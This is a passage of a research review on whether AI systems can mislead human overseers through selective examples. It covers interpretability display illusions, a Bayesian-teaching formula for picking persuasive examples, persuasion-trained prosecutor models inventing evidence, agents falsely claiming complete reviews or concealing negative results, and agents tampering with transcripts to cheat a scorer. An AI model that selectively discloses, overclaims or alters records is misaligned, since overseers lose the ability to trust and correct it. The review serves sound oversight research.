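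Xu asked the models in a fresh conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways. Two of the four gave usable answers, and those two recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the claims where they had wrongly picked a side. Like Enke's participants, they did better when something drew their attention to what they had overlooked. Having a model break the evidence down before it reached a verdict also reduced the errors, but partly because it began to mislabel one-sided evidence as conflicting.

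In Xu's tests on conflicting claims, the LLM judges saw both sides and no interested party had chosen the evidence, so the results don't show whether a judge can correct for selection. A judge reviewing another AI's work might see only the favourable evidence. Xu's tests on claims with too little evidence are closer to that situation, and the models picked a side in those about as often as they did on conflicting claims. A judge that reaches a firm verdict on too little evidence seems unlikely to withhold one because an adviser has left something out, though Xu didn't test this directly.

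### What suspicion costs

An overseer who corrects for selection may reject good work. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) analyses this problem with a model in which a proposer privately sees several options and puts one forward for a reviewer to accept or reject. An option worth $x$ to the proposer is worth $2 - x$ to the reviewer, and a rejection is worth nothing to either. Values of $x$ vary at random around an average of 1, and small values are more common than large ones. About 86% of options benefit both sides.

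Suppose first that the reviewer can never judge what she is offered. The proposer then always puts forward the option with the highest $x$. With $K$ options to choose from, its average value to him is

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{K}.$$

For three options this comes to 1.83, which leaves the reviewer a small average gain. For four it comes to 2.08 and she loses on average, so she should reject everything, even though most options would have helped her.

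Now suppose there are eight options and a one-in-four chance that the reviewer can judge the proposal. The only stable outcome is for her to accept proposals she can't judge some of the time. If she always accepted them, the proposer would pick selfishly too often for that to be wise. If she always rejected them, he would gain nothing by being selfish and would propose only what helped them both, so she ought to accept. In the stable outcome, the proposer offers something good for both sides about 84% of the time, but a reviewer who can't judge the offer accepts it only about 17% of the time. Counting the reviewers who can judge, 34% of proposals are accepted.

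| How the option is chosen | Average gain to proposer | Average gain to reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer picks freely | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| The proposer binds himself to options that help both | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| Chance picks | 0.90 | 1.03 |

Both sides do better if the option is picked at random, provided the reviewer can be sure that it was. The proposer gains about 55% more by giving up the choice, and the reviewer gains about ten times as much.

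Ali and colleagues model the selection of proposals, so their result applies to examples only by analogy. A reviewer in the model who can't judge a proposal sees nothing useful about it, whereas the loan officer sees three accurate records. But she faces a similar choice if she can't tell whether the AI picked them to sway her. If she distrusts the records, she will sometimes disregard a fair sample that supports a sound recommendation. The experiments suggest that many people would instead trust the records too much, and so accept bad recommendations.

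In the model, both sides can benefit when the reviewer is more likely to be able to judge a proposal, mainly because more proposals are accepted. Letting her choose from a list of options can also help both sides if the list covers enough of what was available, but a short list can make acceptance even rarer. In a version where the proposer has to search for options, both sides can end up worse off when he gets better at finding them, because the reviewer has more reason to suspect that he kept looking until he found one that suited him.

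## Can the example displays of interpretability tools mislead?

The loan officer sees only what the bank's AI puts on her screen. An auditor could instead look inside the system, for example to check whether any part of it responds to signs of an applicant's religion. Researchers call this interpretability. They also rely on examples, because people can make little sense of the numbers inside a neural network until they see which inputs produce them.

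The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a part of the network, such as a single neuron, and run thousands of texts or pictures through the network.
2. Record how strongly that part responds to each one.
3. Rank the inputs by the strength of the response and display those at the top of the list (the top-activating examples).
4. Work out what they have in common and write it down as a label.

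Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers now label the output of a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a second network that converts the original network's activity into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given input. Each position on the list is called a feature, and researchers hope it stands for one idea a person would recognise.

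There are too many features for people to label, so a language model usually does the fourth step. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for pictures. A language model reads patch-by-patch descriptions of five of the ten pictures that a feature responds to most strongly, along with the strength of the response to each patch, and proposes a label. A language model then uses the label to predict the feature's responses to the other five pictures and to five random ones. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses.

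Public directories such as Neuronpedia contain many labels like these, and Karne (2026) points out in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* that auditors rely on them. For example, an auditor might use a feature labelled "deception" to watch for deceptive behaviour.

Readers of such a display know that it shows the strongest responses, which should make the selection easier to correct for than it was with the loan officer's three defaulters. But Enke's participants also knew their selection rule, and many still forgot about the numbers they couldn't see. The studies below test interpretability displays directly. In all of them a fixed rule or a researcher picks the examples, so we can't learn from them whether an AI would pick misleading ones.

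### One neuron, three meanings

The worry about these displays goes back to *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021). They ran different sets of text through the same network, an early language model called BERT, and looked at what neuron 221 in its last layer responded to most strongly. In 164,246 questions from the website Quora, it was questions about what a song means, and a researcher who stopped there might have labelled the neuron "song meanings". In 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, it was sentences about historical events that began with a date. In 198,085 sentences from novels, it was sentences about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

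To find out whether other neurons behaved like this, the researchers used four collections of text containing 624,712 sentences in all. Annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern they saw. Each set contained the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, the ten that most strongly activated a "random direction" (an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons), or ten random sentences. Two annotators read each set. They knew which collection it came from, but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

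| Sentences in the set | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences, so they weren't simply imagining the patterns they reported. But each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections, and arbitrary mixtures of neurons looked as meaningful as individual neurons.

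BERT places sentences with similar content close together in a space, and a neuron ranks them along one direction in it, much as houses can be ranked by how far east they are. The ten most easterly houses in Portugal are probably in the same village. A visitor could easily find something they have in common, but it wouldn't tell her what "east" means. In Norway she would find a different village, and looking for the most north-westerly houses would also lead her to a village. The four collections of sentences were like separate countries, because a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy from BERT's internal numbers.

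Bolukbasi and colleagues also blame the annotators for part of the illusion. One annotator found patterns in 56% of the sets, while another found an average of 1.6 patterns per set. Unusual sentences don't explain the illusion, because it persisted without the most unusual 1% of the Quora questions, which had filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens. The researchers found some directions with a consistent meaning, along which certain words became steadily more or less common in all four collections, but they think these directions would be hard to spot from the top examples.

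Nobody had tried to mislead the annotators. A separate claim is that a model could influence what such a display shows. On this point, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) cites earlier work showing that explanations based only on the strongest responses are easy to manipulate.

Drawing examples from a more varied pool of text may reduce accidental errors. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, a large text collection assembled from many smaller ones, and each set of top examples came from at least two of them. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest responses all came from one kind of text.

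Even with a broad pool, the results can depend on chance. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored feature labels for two language models in four ways, while varying the text collection, the random draw of examples from it, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. On three of the four scores, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another draw of the same collection about as little as expected by chance. Average scores stayed fairly stable, so anyone looking only at those would have missed the problem.

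Some differences between collections are legitimate, because a feature may really respond only to computer code, for example. But van der Ben and colleagues also found unstable results between two collections of general web text. The labels remained similar by automatic measures of meaning, unlike in the case of neuron 221, where the apparent meaning changed. How accurate a label looks, however, depends on which examples the tester happens to draw.

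A feature's label can score well even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models whose internal settings were random. In many cases, the features' labels scored about as well as those from trained models. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the idea it names. The BERT annotators similarly found clear patterns for random directions.

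### What the top of the list leaves out

Suppose a feature responds to 1,000 of 100,000 pictures, and the label "red sports car" fits all ten of the pictures it responds to most strongly. But suppose only 100 of the 1,000 show red sports cars, and the feature doesn't respond to another 100 pictures of red sports cars in the collection. An auditor who used the feature to find red sports cars would miss half of them and get 900 false alarms. If we treat each response as on or off, the correlation between the label and the feature is about 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match.

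Studies that asked people to rate labels usually showed them only the top examples, so this label would have passed. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead estimated the correlation over the whole collection. The team used five methods to label 100 neurons from each of two image models, and online workers marked which pictures contained the thing each label named. Checking one label against every picture would have cost about $600, so the team used a weighted sample of 90 pictures, which cost $0.72.

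The only method designed to explain the whole range of responses did best. Its labels had an average correlation of 0.19, while the other four methods averaged between 0.12 and 0.16. These figures may be too low, because the workers made mistakes about 13% of the time, which tends to lower a correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues also expect top examples to describe the features of a sparse autoencoder better than they describe single neurons.

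Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested how well people recognise a feature from strong and weak responses, without using labels. Each question showed five short texts. Four activated the feature to a similar degree, and the task was to find the one that didn't, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They took the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model, and were right 65% of the time overall and 78% when the responses were strongest. They also gave the test to language models. Accuracy on the test was up to 20 points lower for the weakest tenth of responses than for the strongest.

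That is still well above chance, so the weak responses carry some meaning, though it may differ from the meaning of the strongest ones. In another version, all five texts activated the feature, but four came from the strongest tenth of responses and one from the weakest. The language model Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51% of the time, which it couldn't have done if the strong examples were typical of the rest. Llama did no better than chance at finding a strong example among weak ones. If the weak examples were just milder cases of the same idea, as "disappointed" is a milder case of "heartbroken", the strong example should have stood out too.

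*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), describes a feature that helps a language model predict the word "board". If the model has already read "blackboard", the feature responds when "black" appears again. The researchers wrote a program to detect this pattern and compared its results with the feature's responses. The strong responses matched closely, but some of the weak ones, which come lower down a ranked list of examples, occurred where the pattern was absent. Kissane and colleagues think these false positives have mundane causes, but an auditor who treated every response as a detection would still have to deal with them.

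### Labels that fail when someone tests them

A label can be wrong because the feature also responds to other things. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested automatically labelled features of the language model Llama 3.1 on new texts. A feature labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model the start of a sentence about a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, supposedly about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also responded to exposure in photography.

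Other labels proved accurate, including one for regret and mourning. A second coffee feature, from a different layer, worked in German and Japanese as well as English. Ronge and colleagues chose their cases as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common wrong labels are.

In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write texts to fit each label and checked whether the texts activated the feature. Neuronpedia's default labels scored between 16% and 38%, depending on the model and layer. Labels that stronger language models wrote from the same kind of evidence scored between 19% and 56%, and those from the researchers' own method scored between 27% and 58%. In one case, the default label was about web development and programming instructions, but a text about HTML buttons did not activate the feature. The new label named the programming language Dart, and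 a text about Dart activated the feature very strongly.

A low score on this test doesn't always mean the label is wrong, because the feature may respond to only some of the texts that express an idea. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated the two problems by testing features without using their labels. They gave a language model a feature's examples, asked for similar texts, and checked how many of them activated the feature. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features whose labels had scored at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer.

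To check whether the new texts were simply poor imitations, the researchers had people rate them blind. The raters judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that really were examples. So about 6% of these well-labelled features often failed to activate on texts where a reader of the display would have expected them to. The true share could be higher, since the study excluded rare features and those that needed a long context.

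These gaps matter most when they follow a pattern. Karne tested features that responded to both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, which suggests that they track meaning. Features whose labels described the sentence's content failed to respond up to four times as often to a Serbian version as to a reworded English one. Serbian has two alphabets, and the failures were up to 1.35 times as common in Cyrillic as in Latin script, although the words were identical. A reader could not have predicted these failures from the labels. If a "deception" feature had the same weakness, an auditor could miss deception in Serbian that she would have caught in English. The fourfold figure is an upper bound because Karne selected the features for responding to English and Russian, but this selection doesn't affect the comparison between alphabets.

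### Adding weaker and contrary examples

One remedy is to show examples from the whole range of responses. Kissane and colleagues' display already included some from randomly chosen strengths. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that labels scored significantly better when a language model wrote them from examples across the range rather than from only the top ones. The choice of examples mattered more than their number, since adding more soon stopped helping. Recent work often combines top examples with examples from across the range. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the model that writes a label is given up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the range.

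Even examples that span a feature's full range of responses don't show which details have no effect on it. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Activation to Intervention* that two features can respond to the same part of nearly the same bird pictures, even though one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other tracks how dense it is. They tested whether showing pictures that activate a feature only weakly would help a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, predict the feature's responses. The model saw two new pictures that were similar overall but produced very different responses, and had to pick the one that activated the feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the model's accuracy for features from one of the two image networks they studied.

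| What GPT-5.6 Terra saw | Birds | Cars | Mixed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written label only | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Strongest pictures | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Strongest and weakest pictures | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus altered pictures | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Adding the weakest pictures raised accuracy in every test, by 1.7 to 6.9 points across both networks. The written label was less useful than the strongest pictures, even though the same model had written it from top examples, so replacing those examples with a label loses some information. The altered pictures, which show what changes when the researchers turn a feature up or down, helped a little more with birds and cars but not with mixed objects. Even with all this evidence, the model was wrong about a quarter of the time, though Gu and colleagues had chosen pairs that looked alike.

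Contrary examples work best when they closely resemble the strong ones. If cats often sit in cardboard boxes, the top ten pictures for a neuron that responds to boxes may be full of cats, and someone might label the neuron "cat". Pictures of cats without boxes would expose the mistake, but random pictures of cars or beaches wouldn't. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each strong picture with the most similar picture that produces a below-average response. This changed one label from "spider" to "spider web", which activated the feature more strongly.

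Their method represents each picture as a list of numbers and subtracts what the two pictures in a pair have in common. It then picks the label closest to what remains. To test the labels, the researchers generated pictures from them and measured the responses. These were about 14% stronger on average than with the earlier method they extended. Gains on their other measures were small.

The subtraction can also go too far. One feature responded to elephants, and its contrary pictures showed other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting what they shared removed the idea of an animal, so the method gave "elephant tree", a plant. Subtracting half as much gave "African elephant". It also worked better on pictures of skin lesions, where the strong and contrary examples were almost identical.

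The studies of these remedies use different scores, so it is hard to say which remedy works best. Chiaburu and colleagues compared several established measures of how interpretable an image network's features are, and found that they correlated neither with each other nor with the label score described earlier. A display that improves one score may therefore not improve another.

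## Can AI systems pick persuasive examples, and do they do so unprompted?

To steer its overseers, an AI would need the skill to find examples that persuade a particular person and a tendency to use that skill unprompted. Researchers have tested the skill fairly directly, mostly by telling or training a model to persuade. They also have good evidence of a related tendency in AI agents to leave inconvenient facts out of their reports. But that evidence applies to comparison cases only by analogy, and it does little to explain why the agents omit those facts.

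### A formula for picking examples

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, treat explaining an AI as a kind of teaching. A teacher wants a learner to reach some belief $T$ and can show her any set of examples $x$ from a pool. In their method, Bayesian teaching, the chance that the teacher picks a given set is

$$P(x \mid T) \propto P(T \mid x)\,P(x).$$

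$P(T \mid x)$ is a learner model's estimate of how strongly she would believe $T$ after seeing $x$. $P(x)$ is a starting preference that does not depend on the learner, and might favour sets short enough to read. The teacher multiplies the two for every set in the pool, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the bank's AI can show the loan officer one of three sets of past borrowers, with no starting preference among them.

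| Set shown | Officer's predicted belief in a default | Chance of showing it if $T$ is "will default" | Chance of showing it if $T$ is "will repay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three who defaulted | 90% | 60% | 7% |
| Some of each | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Three who repaid | 10% | 7% | 60% |

The last two columns have the same applicant and bank records and differ only in the target. Yang and colleagues intend $T$ to be a fact about the AI, such as the label it gave a picture, but the formula works equally well when $T$ is false. The formula also implies that a manipulator would need a varied pool of examples and a good model of the overseer. Yang and colleagues warn that an inaccurate model of the learner produces confusing explanations, and such a model would make manipulation unreliable for the same reason.

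In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) tried the method on 631 people. Participants predicted which of two labels an image classifier would give a picture. Some saw two example pictures for each label, chosen by a program that looked for examples that would lead a second neural network, its model of the learner, to the classifier's answer. If the classifier had called a barn a flagpole, the program looked for pictures of barns and flagpoles that would make "flagpole" seem the likely answer. Other participants saw examples picked without regard to how helpful they were, or no examples. Some also saw heat maps.

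When the classifier was right, people who saw the chosen examples predicted its answer more often than people who saw randomly picked ones, but when it was wrong, the choice of examples made no significant difference. People who saw both chosen examples and heat maps predicted the classifier's answer more often than people who saw neither (55.0% against 49.8%), but the heat maps seem to account for most of the gain.

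So the method could strengthen a conclusion that people already leaned towards, but it couldn't convince them that a classifier would call an obvious barn a flagpole. This is somewhat reassuring when overseers can see the right answer for themselves, but less so for the loan officer, who can't see whether an applicant will repay. However, the baseball experiment by Glasgow and colleagues did pull people away from an obvious answer, using pictures whose neighbours the researchers knew to be misleading.

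The stand-in network may also have been a poor model of people in the cases where the classifier went wrong. A model built from people's decisions might do better. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) found that explanations tuned to such a model moved people's decisions towards chosen targets, and that people rarely noticed anything odd.

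### Knowing what to leave out

A language model might not need a formula if it can work out for itself which facts to mention. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested this with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. In their game, a persuader knows how each of three policy proposals will affect three things, such as the safety of language models and the speed of their development. The listener knows only five of these nine facts. The researchers designed every game so that the listener would switch to the persuader's proposal after learning two particular facts, but would prefer a different proposal after learning all nine.

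In one game, the persuader wanted the listener to choose proposal A, but the listener initially favoured C. The persuader could win by saying that A would speed up development and that C would make models less safe. If the persuader had also said that B would speed up development and increase public trust, the listener would have chosen B. The persuader could therefore win only by telling some of the truth and withholding the rest.

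The persuader could see what the listener knew and valued in half of the set-ups, and had to ask in the other half. The table shows how often the listener chose the persuader's proposal.

| Listener | o3, told | o3, not told | Human persuader, told | Human persuader, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that responds only to facts | 65% | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| A person with assigned values | 66% | 51% | 35% | 34% |
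| A person with their own values | 94% | 43% | 54% | 37% |

The first row is the best test of selective disclosure, because charm and rhetoric have no effect on the program. When o3 knew what the listener knew and valued, it found a winning selection of facts almost three times as often as people did. When it had to find out what the listener knew and valued, it did no better than chance. It asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game against 6.1) and disclosed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5), which tended to include facts it should have withheld.

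o3 did much better against people, but mostly for other reasons. Moore and colleagues worked out how the program would have responded to the same messages that o3 sent to people with assigned values. It would have chosen o3's proposal in only 17% of the games where o3 was told about the listener, and in 2% of the others. People may have gone along with a persuader when it cost them nothing, and some found a proposal that suited both sides. The human results are also shakier. The researchers discarded more than half of those games, mainly because the listener's first choice didn't fit their values, and the 94% figure rests on 18 games.

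A bank's AI would often be in the position where o3 did well, because it would know what the officer cares about from written lending rules and would know what was already on her screen. Later models may also no longer share o3's reluctance to ask questions, though this experiment can't show that. The experiment shows o3's skill only under instruction, because the researchers told it which proposal to promote.

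### What training for persuasion does to evidence

An AI could also learn to persuade because its training rewards it for winning people over. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied this with real criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor and chose evidence from a fixed list. After each of three speeches, a larger model playing the juror reported how likely it was to convict. In training, the researchers rewarded the prosecutor for raising that probability, but not for accuracy.

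The training made the prosecutor models more persuasive. With a juror who started at a 10% chance of convicting, the smaller of the two main models raised that chance by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 points afterwards. But it also invented more than six pieces of evidence per trial after training, up from about one, and misrepresented real evidence more often. The habit carried over to two games it hadn't trained on, in which it played a house seller and a nutritionist.

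These models learned to make evidence up, although they could have learned to choose true evidence better. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, so lying wasn't the only way to earn the reward. Wei and colleagues think the training favours whichever rewarded behaviour is easiest to find.

A juror who checked every claim against the list might have pushed the prosecutor towards selective disclosure instead. The study wasn't designed to detect that, since it counted eleven kinds of bad persuasion, including false information and misrepresentation, but had no separate category for leaving evidence out. The most successful remedy combined guidance on acceptable strategies, some honest demonstrations and penalties for the bad ones. A prosecutor trained that way could switch from inventing witnesses to omitting the defendant's alibi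 and still appear to have improved.

### Reports that hide the gaps

The agents in the next group of studies had no instructions to persuade anyone. They did a task and then reported on it, which is closer to how overseers deal with AI systems in practice.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models up to five review jobs each, such as checking a billing service's code for security problems or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Each model could take in all the files for a job at once, and the instructions asked it to explain the scope of its review. The researchers then compared its report with the log of what it had opened. They leniently counted a file as read if the model had seen a single line that appeared nowhere else.

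Even so, agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. An LLM judge sorted the reports from those runs into three kinds. The table shows the results for four of the models and the overall result.

| Model | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
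| GPT-5.6-luna | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| All 12 models | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Adding the last two columns gives the share of incomplete runs with a misleading report, which ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Most of Grok-4.6's reports didn't mention the gap, while Claude Opus 5's either disclosed it or made a false claim.

A code review is a selection, because the agent goes through a pool of files and reports only the few problems it thinks matter. A short list is reassuring only if the agent checked every file. Reports that falsely claimed a complete review misled readers about the size of the pool the agent had selected from, which is what an overseer most needs to know to correct for selection. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that made this false claim missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents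 that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

The researchers made the jobs demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't describe agents' work in general. However, the problem seems hard to fix. In a follow-up with six of the models, requiring agents to share the work among several copies increased the number of files read, but it didn't make reports on incomplete reviews more honest, and it made those from the Claude models less honest.

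Agents can also leave out what their findings mean. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight combinations of model and software on 100 research problems drawn from published science. Each agent had to plan a study, run it, write it up and review its own report. In 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent identified a critical flaw in its own work but reported the unrevised conclusion. In 78.1%, it overclaimed and concealed negative results. One agent worked out that the baseline for its comparison was broken, did not make the one-line code fix, and opened its summary with a claim that depended on that baseline.

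An AI agent did the labelling for these figures. Its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 50 runs, but Fei and colleagues are less confident in labels that depend on judging an agent's self-awareness, including those behind the 82.5% figure. They think the agents lack a habit of checking and revising. An agent writes its self-review as one more piece of text, and nothing in the system forces the agent to change its conclusion.

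### Real numbers from the wrong place

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced 256 numerical claims in papers that AI agents had written. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's own files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A reader who searched the files for such a number would find it and might accept the claim. This is close to the problem of the true but misleading example, although the mix-up could easily be an accident, and the wrong number needn't make the results look better.

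Alfaqeeh and colleagues also describe InnovationEval (Owen, 2026), a study in which the selective reporting is less likely to have been accidental. Agents ran many almost identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Their transcripts showed that they were aware of the practice. Once Owen removed the selection that fell outside the task, little of the claimed improvement was left. This is the closest case to an AI choosing flattering examples unprompted, though the examples were the agents' own results, not comparison cases. Deciding in advance which run counted would have prevented it.

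One case study found no cherry-picking by AI agents. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days to answer it and $3,000 to spend on the model. In a survey beforehand, seven of the 11 collaborators who answered this question expected the agents to cherry-pick results or search for a statistically significant one. Instead, the logs showed that the agents started with marketable claims, dropped them when the tests failed, and wrote papers about negative results. A rerun of one project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also ended in an honest negative finding. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers rejected both of the agents' main papers, but for weak research and bad writing.

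An agent can report every result honestly and still have chosen examples on which its method was likely to look good. One agent tested its method on a handful of writing-style traits, and its own AI reviewer objected that it had picked "the friendliest possible case". A human expert made much the same complaint.

The choice of model doesn't explain the contrast with Fei's results. Fei's eight combinations also included Claude Opus 4.8, and concealing negative results was one of the ten most common failures for all of them. Kirgis's agents went through repeated rounds of critical AI review, which may have made exaggerated claims hard to maintain. They also produced only two main papers, too few to tell how often agents behave this well.

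### Carelessness, habit or strategy

Suppose the bank's AI reviews an applicant's file, skips two documents and reports that everything is in order. It may have been careless and failed to track what it skipped. It may have a learned habit of writing reports that sound complete, because its training rewarded them. Or it may have acted strategically, not mentioning the skipped documents because it predicted that the officer would then approve its work.

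Carelessness, habit and strategic deception can all produce the same report. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call deception strategic only if there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and chose its output for that reason. They call misleading output without such evidence "behavioural", which covers both carelessness and habit.

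The data can sometimes rule out carelessness. Fei's agents wrote the flaw down before ignoring it, and Owen's transcripts showed awareness of the selection. In other cases, carelessness remains a good explanation. Wei and colleagues asked their prosecutor models whether claims the models had invented were accurate facts about the case. The models often said yes, and they became worse at recognising inventions as training went on. They also did worse when asked in the middle of a trial than when asked the question on its own. So at least some of the invented evidence came from confusion.

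Smyth's results are harder to interpret. Each agent had access to a log of opened files, but an agent that overstated how much it had read might not have checked it. A merely careless agent should sometimes understate its reading too, so counting understatements would be one way to look for carelessness. The study doesn't count them, because it groups together all runs that opened every file, whatever the report said.

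Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways that training could create a habit of misleading reporting. The people or programs grading an agent may have been unable to tell a finished job from a convincing report of one, so they rewarded both. Alternatively, the training jobs may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, so they never learned to separate doing the work from saying they had done it. Some evidence supports the first idea. OpenAI blamed o3's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. It reported reducing the problem by giving the model impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Yet three later OpenAI models in Smyth's study misled readers in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

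None of these studies can separate habit from strategy, because none varied what the agent stood to gain. A simple test would tell the agent in some runs that the overseer will compare its report with the log, and in others that she will see only the report. A fixed habit should produce about the same omissions in both. Admitting gaps only when it expected a check would suggest strategy. Shi and colleagues list this kind of comparison as one of four methods. The others are reading the model's written reasoning, comparing its stated intentions with its later actions, and looking inside the network for signs that it represents the truth while saying something else.

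The most suggestive evidence of strategy comes from a case of forgery. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked actions. Agents that alter a record because they expect someone to inspect it are taking their overseer into account. The omissions in ordinary reports don't establish that agents are doing this.

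The right remedy depends on whether an AI selects persuasive examples out of habit or as a strategy. Better training signals might correct a habit, but a strategic AI might respond to a new check by finding omissions that the check doesn't cover.

### The experiment that is missing

A limited search of recent papers found no direct test of the loan officer's problem. In such a test, a model would make a decision and then choose past cases from a known pool to show an overseer. Researchers could compare its choices with a random sample and with the nearest neighbours, and check whether the choices became more one-sided when the decision was wrong or when the model believed that its approval depended on them.

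The closest studies each address only part of this question. Yao and colleagues chose the precedents themselves. In Moore's study, o3 picked facts because it was instructed to, and in Owen's, the agents picked from their own results.

Choosing examples well may be harder than it sounds when the overseer is an AI. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports attempts to convey a criterion to language models by adding examples to the criterion's definition. It tested several ways of choosing the examples, including some based on the judge model's own verdicts, and none did better than arbitrary examples with the same kind of label. These examples were meant to communicate a standard, so the result may not carry over to examples chosen to win approval for a particular decision.

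Existing tests of AI honesty are unlikely to fill the gap. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 of them. All 50 test for false statements, but only nine test for omissions. Three touch on statements that are true but misleading, and none focuses on them.

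## Does a second party with opposing evidence protect the overseer?

Suppose the bank gives the loan officer a second AI to argue against whatever the first one recommends. The first AI shows her three similar borrowers who defaulted. The second can search the same records and show her some who repaid, so she no longer has to guess whether such borrowers exist.

Researchers call this arrangement debate and compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer to a less informed judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy.

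Consultancy and debate experiments are the closest existing tests of an AI choosing what its overseer sees. They directly test advisers who select quotations, but they apply to comparison cases only by analogy. In most of them, the researchers also told the adviser which answer to defend.

### Judging a story from quotations

The best-known experiments use science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. The judge has to choose between two answers to a question about a story she can't read. An adviser who has the full text argues for one answer, quoting short passages in support. Software marks each quotation that matches the text, so the adviser can choose which passages to show but can't pass off an invented one as verified. In consultancy, the adviser defends the right answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. In debate, a second adviser defends the other answer and can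 quote from the same story.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) collected 953 decisions from 21 human judges advised by GPT-4-Turbo. Judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. The researchers then read the transcripts of all 161 mistakes and recorded the causes, sometimes several for one mistake.

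| Cause | Share of consultancy mistakes | Share of debate mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a wrong-side consultant | 74% | – |
| Judge trusted a wrong-side consultant who had no plausible evidence | 14% | – |
| Adviser for the right answer chose quotations badly | 13% | 67% |
| Right answer was hard to show by quoting | 5% | 26% |
| Judge misread the exchange or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |

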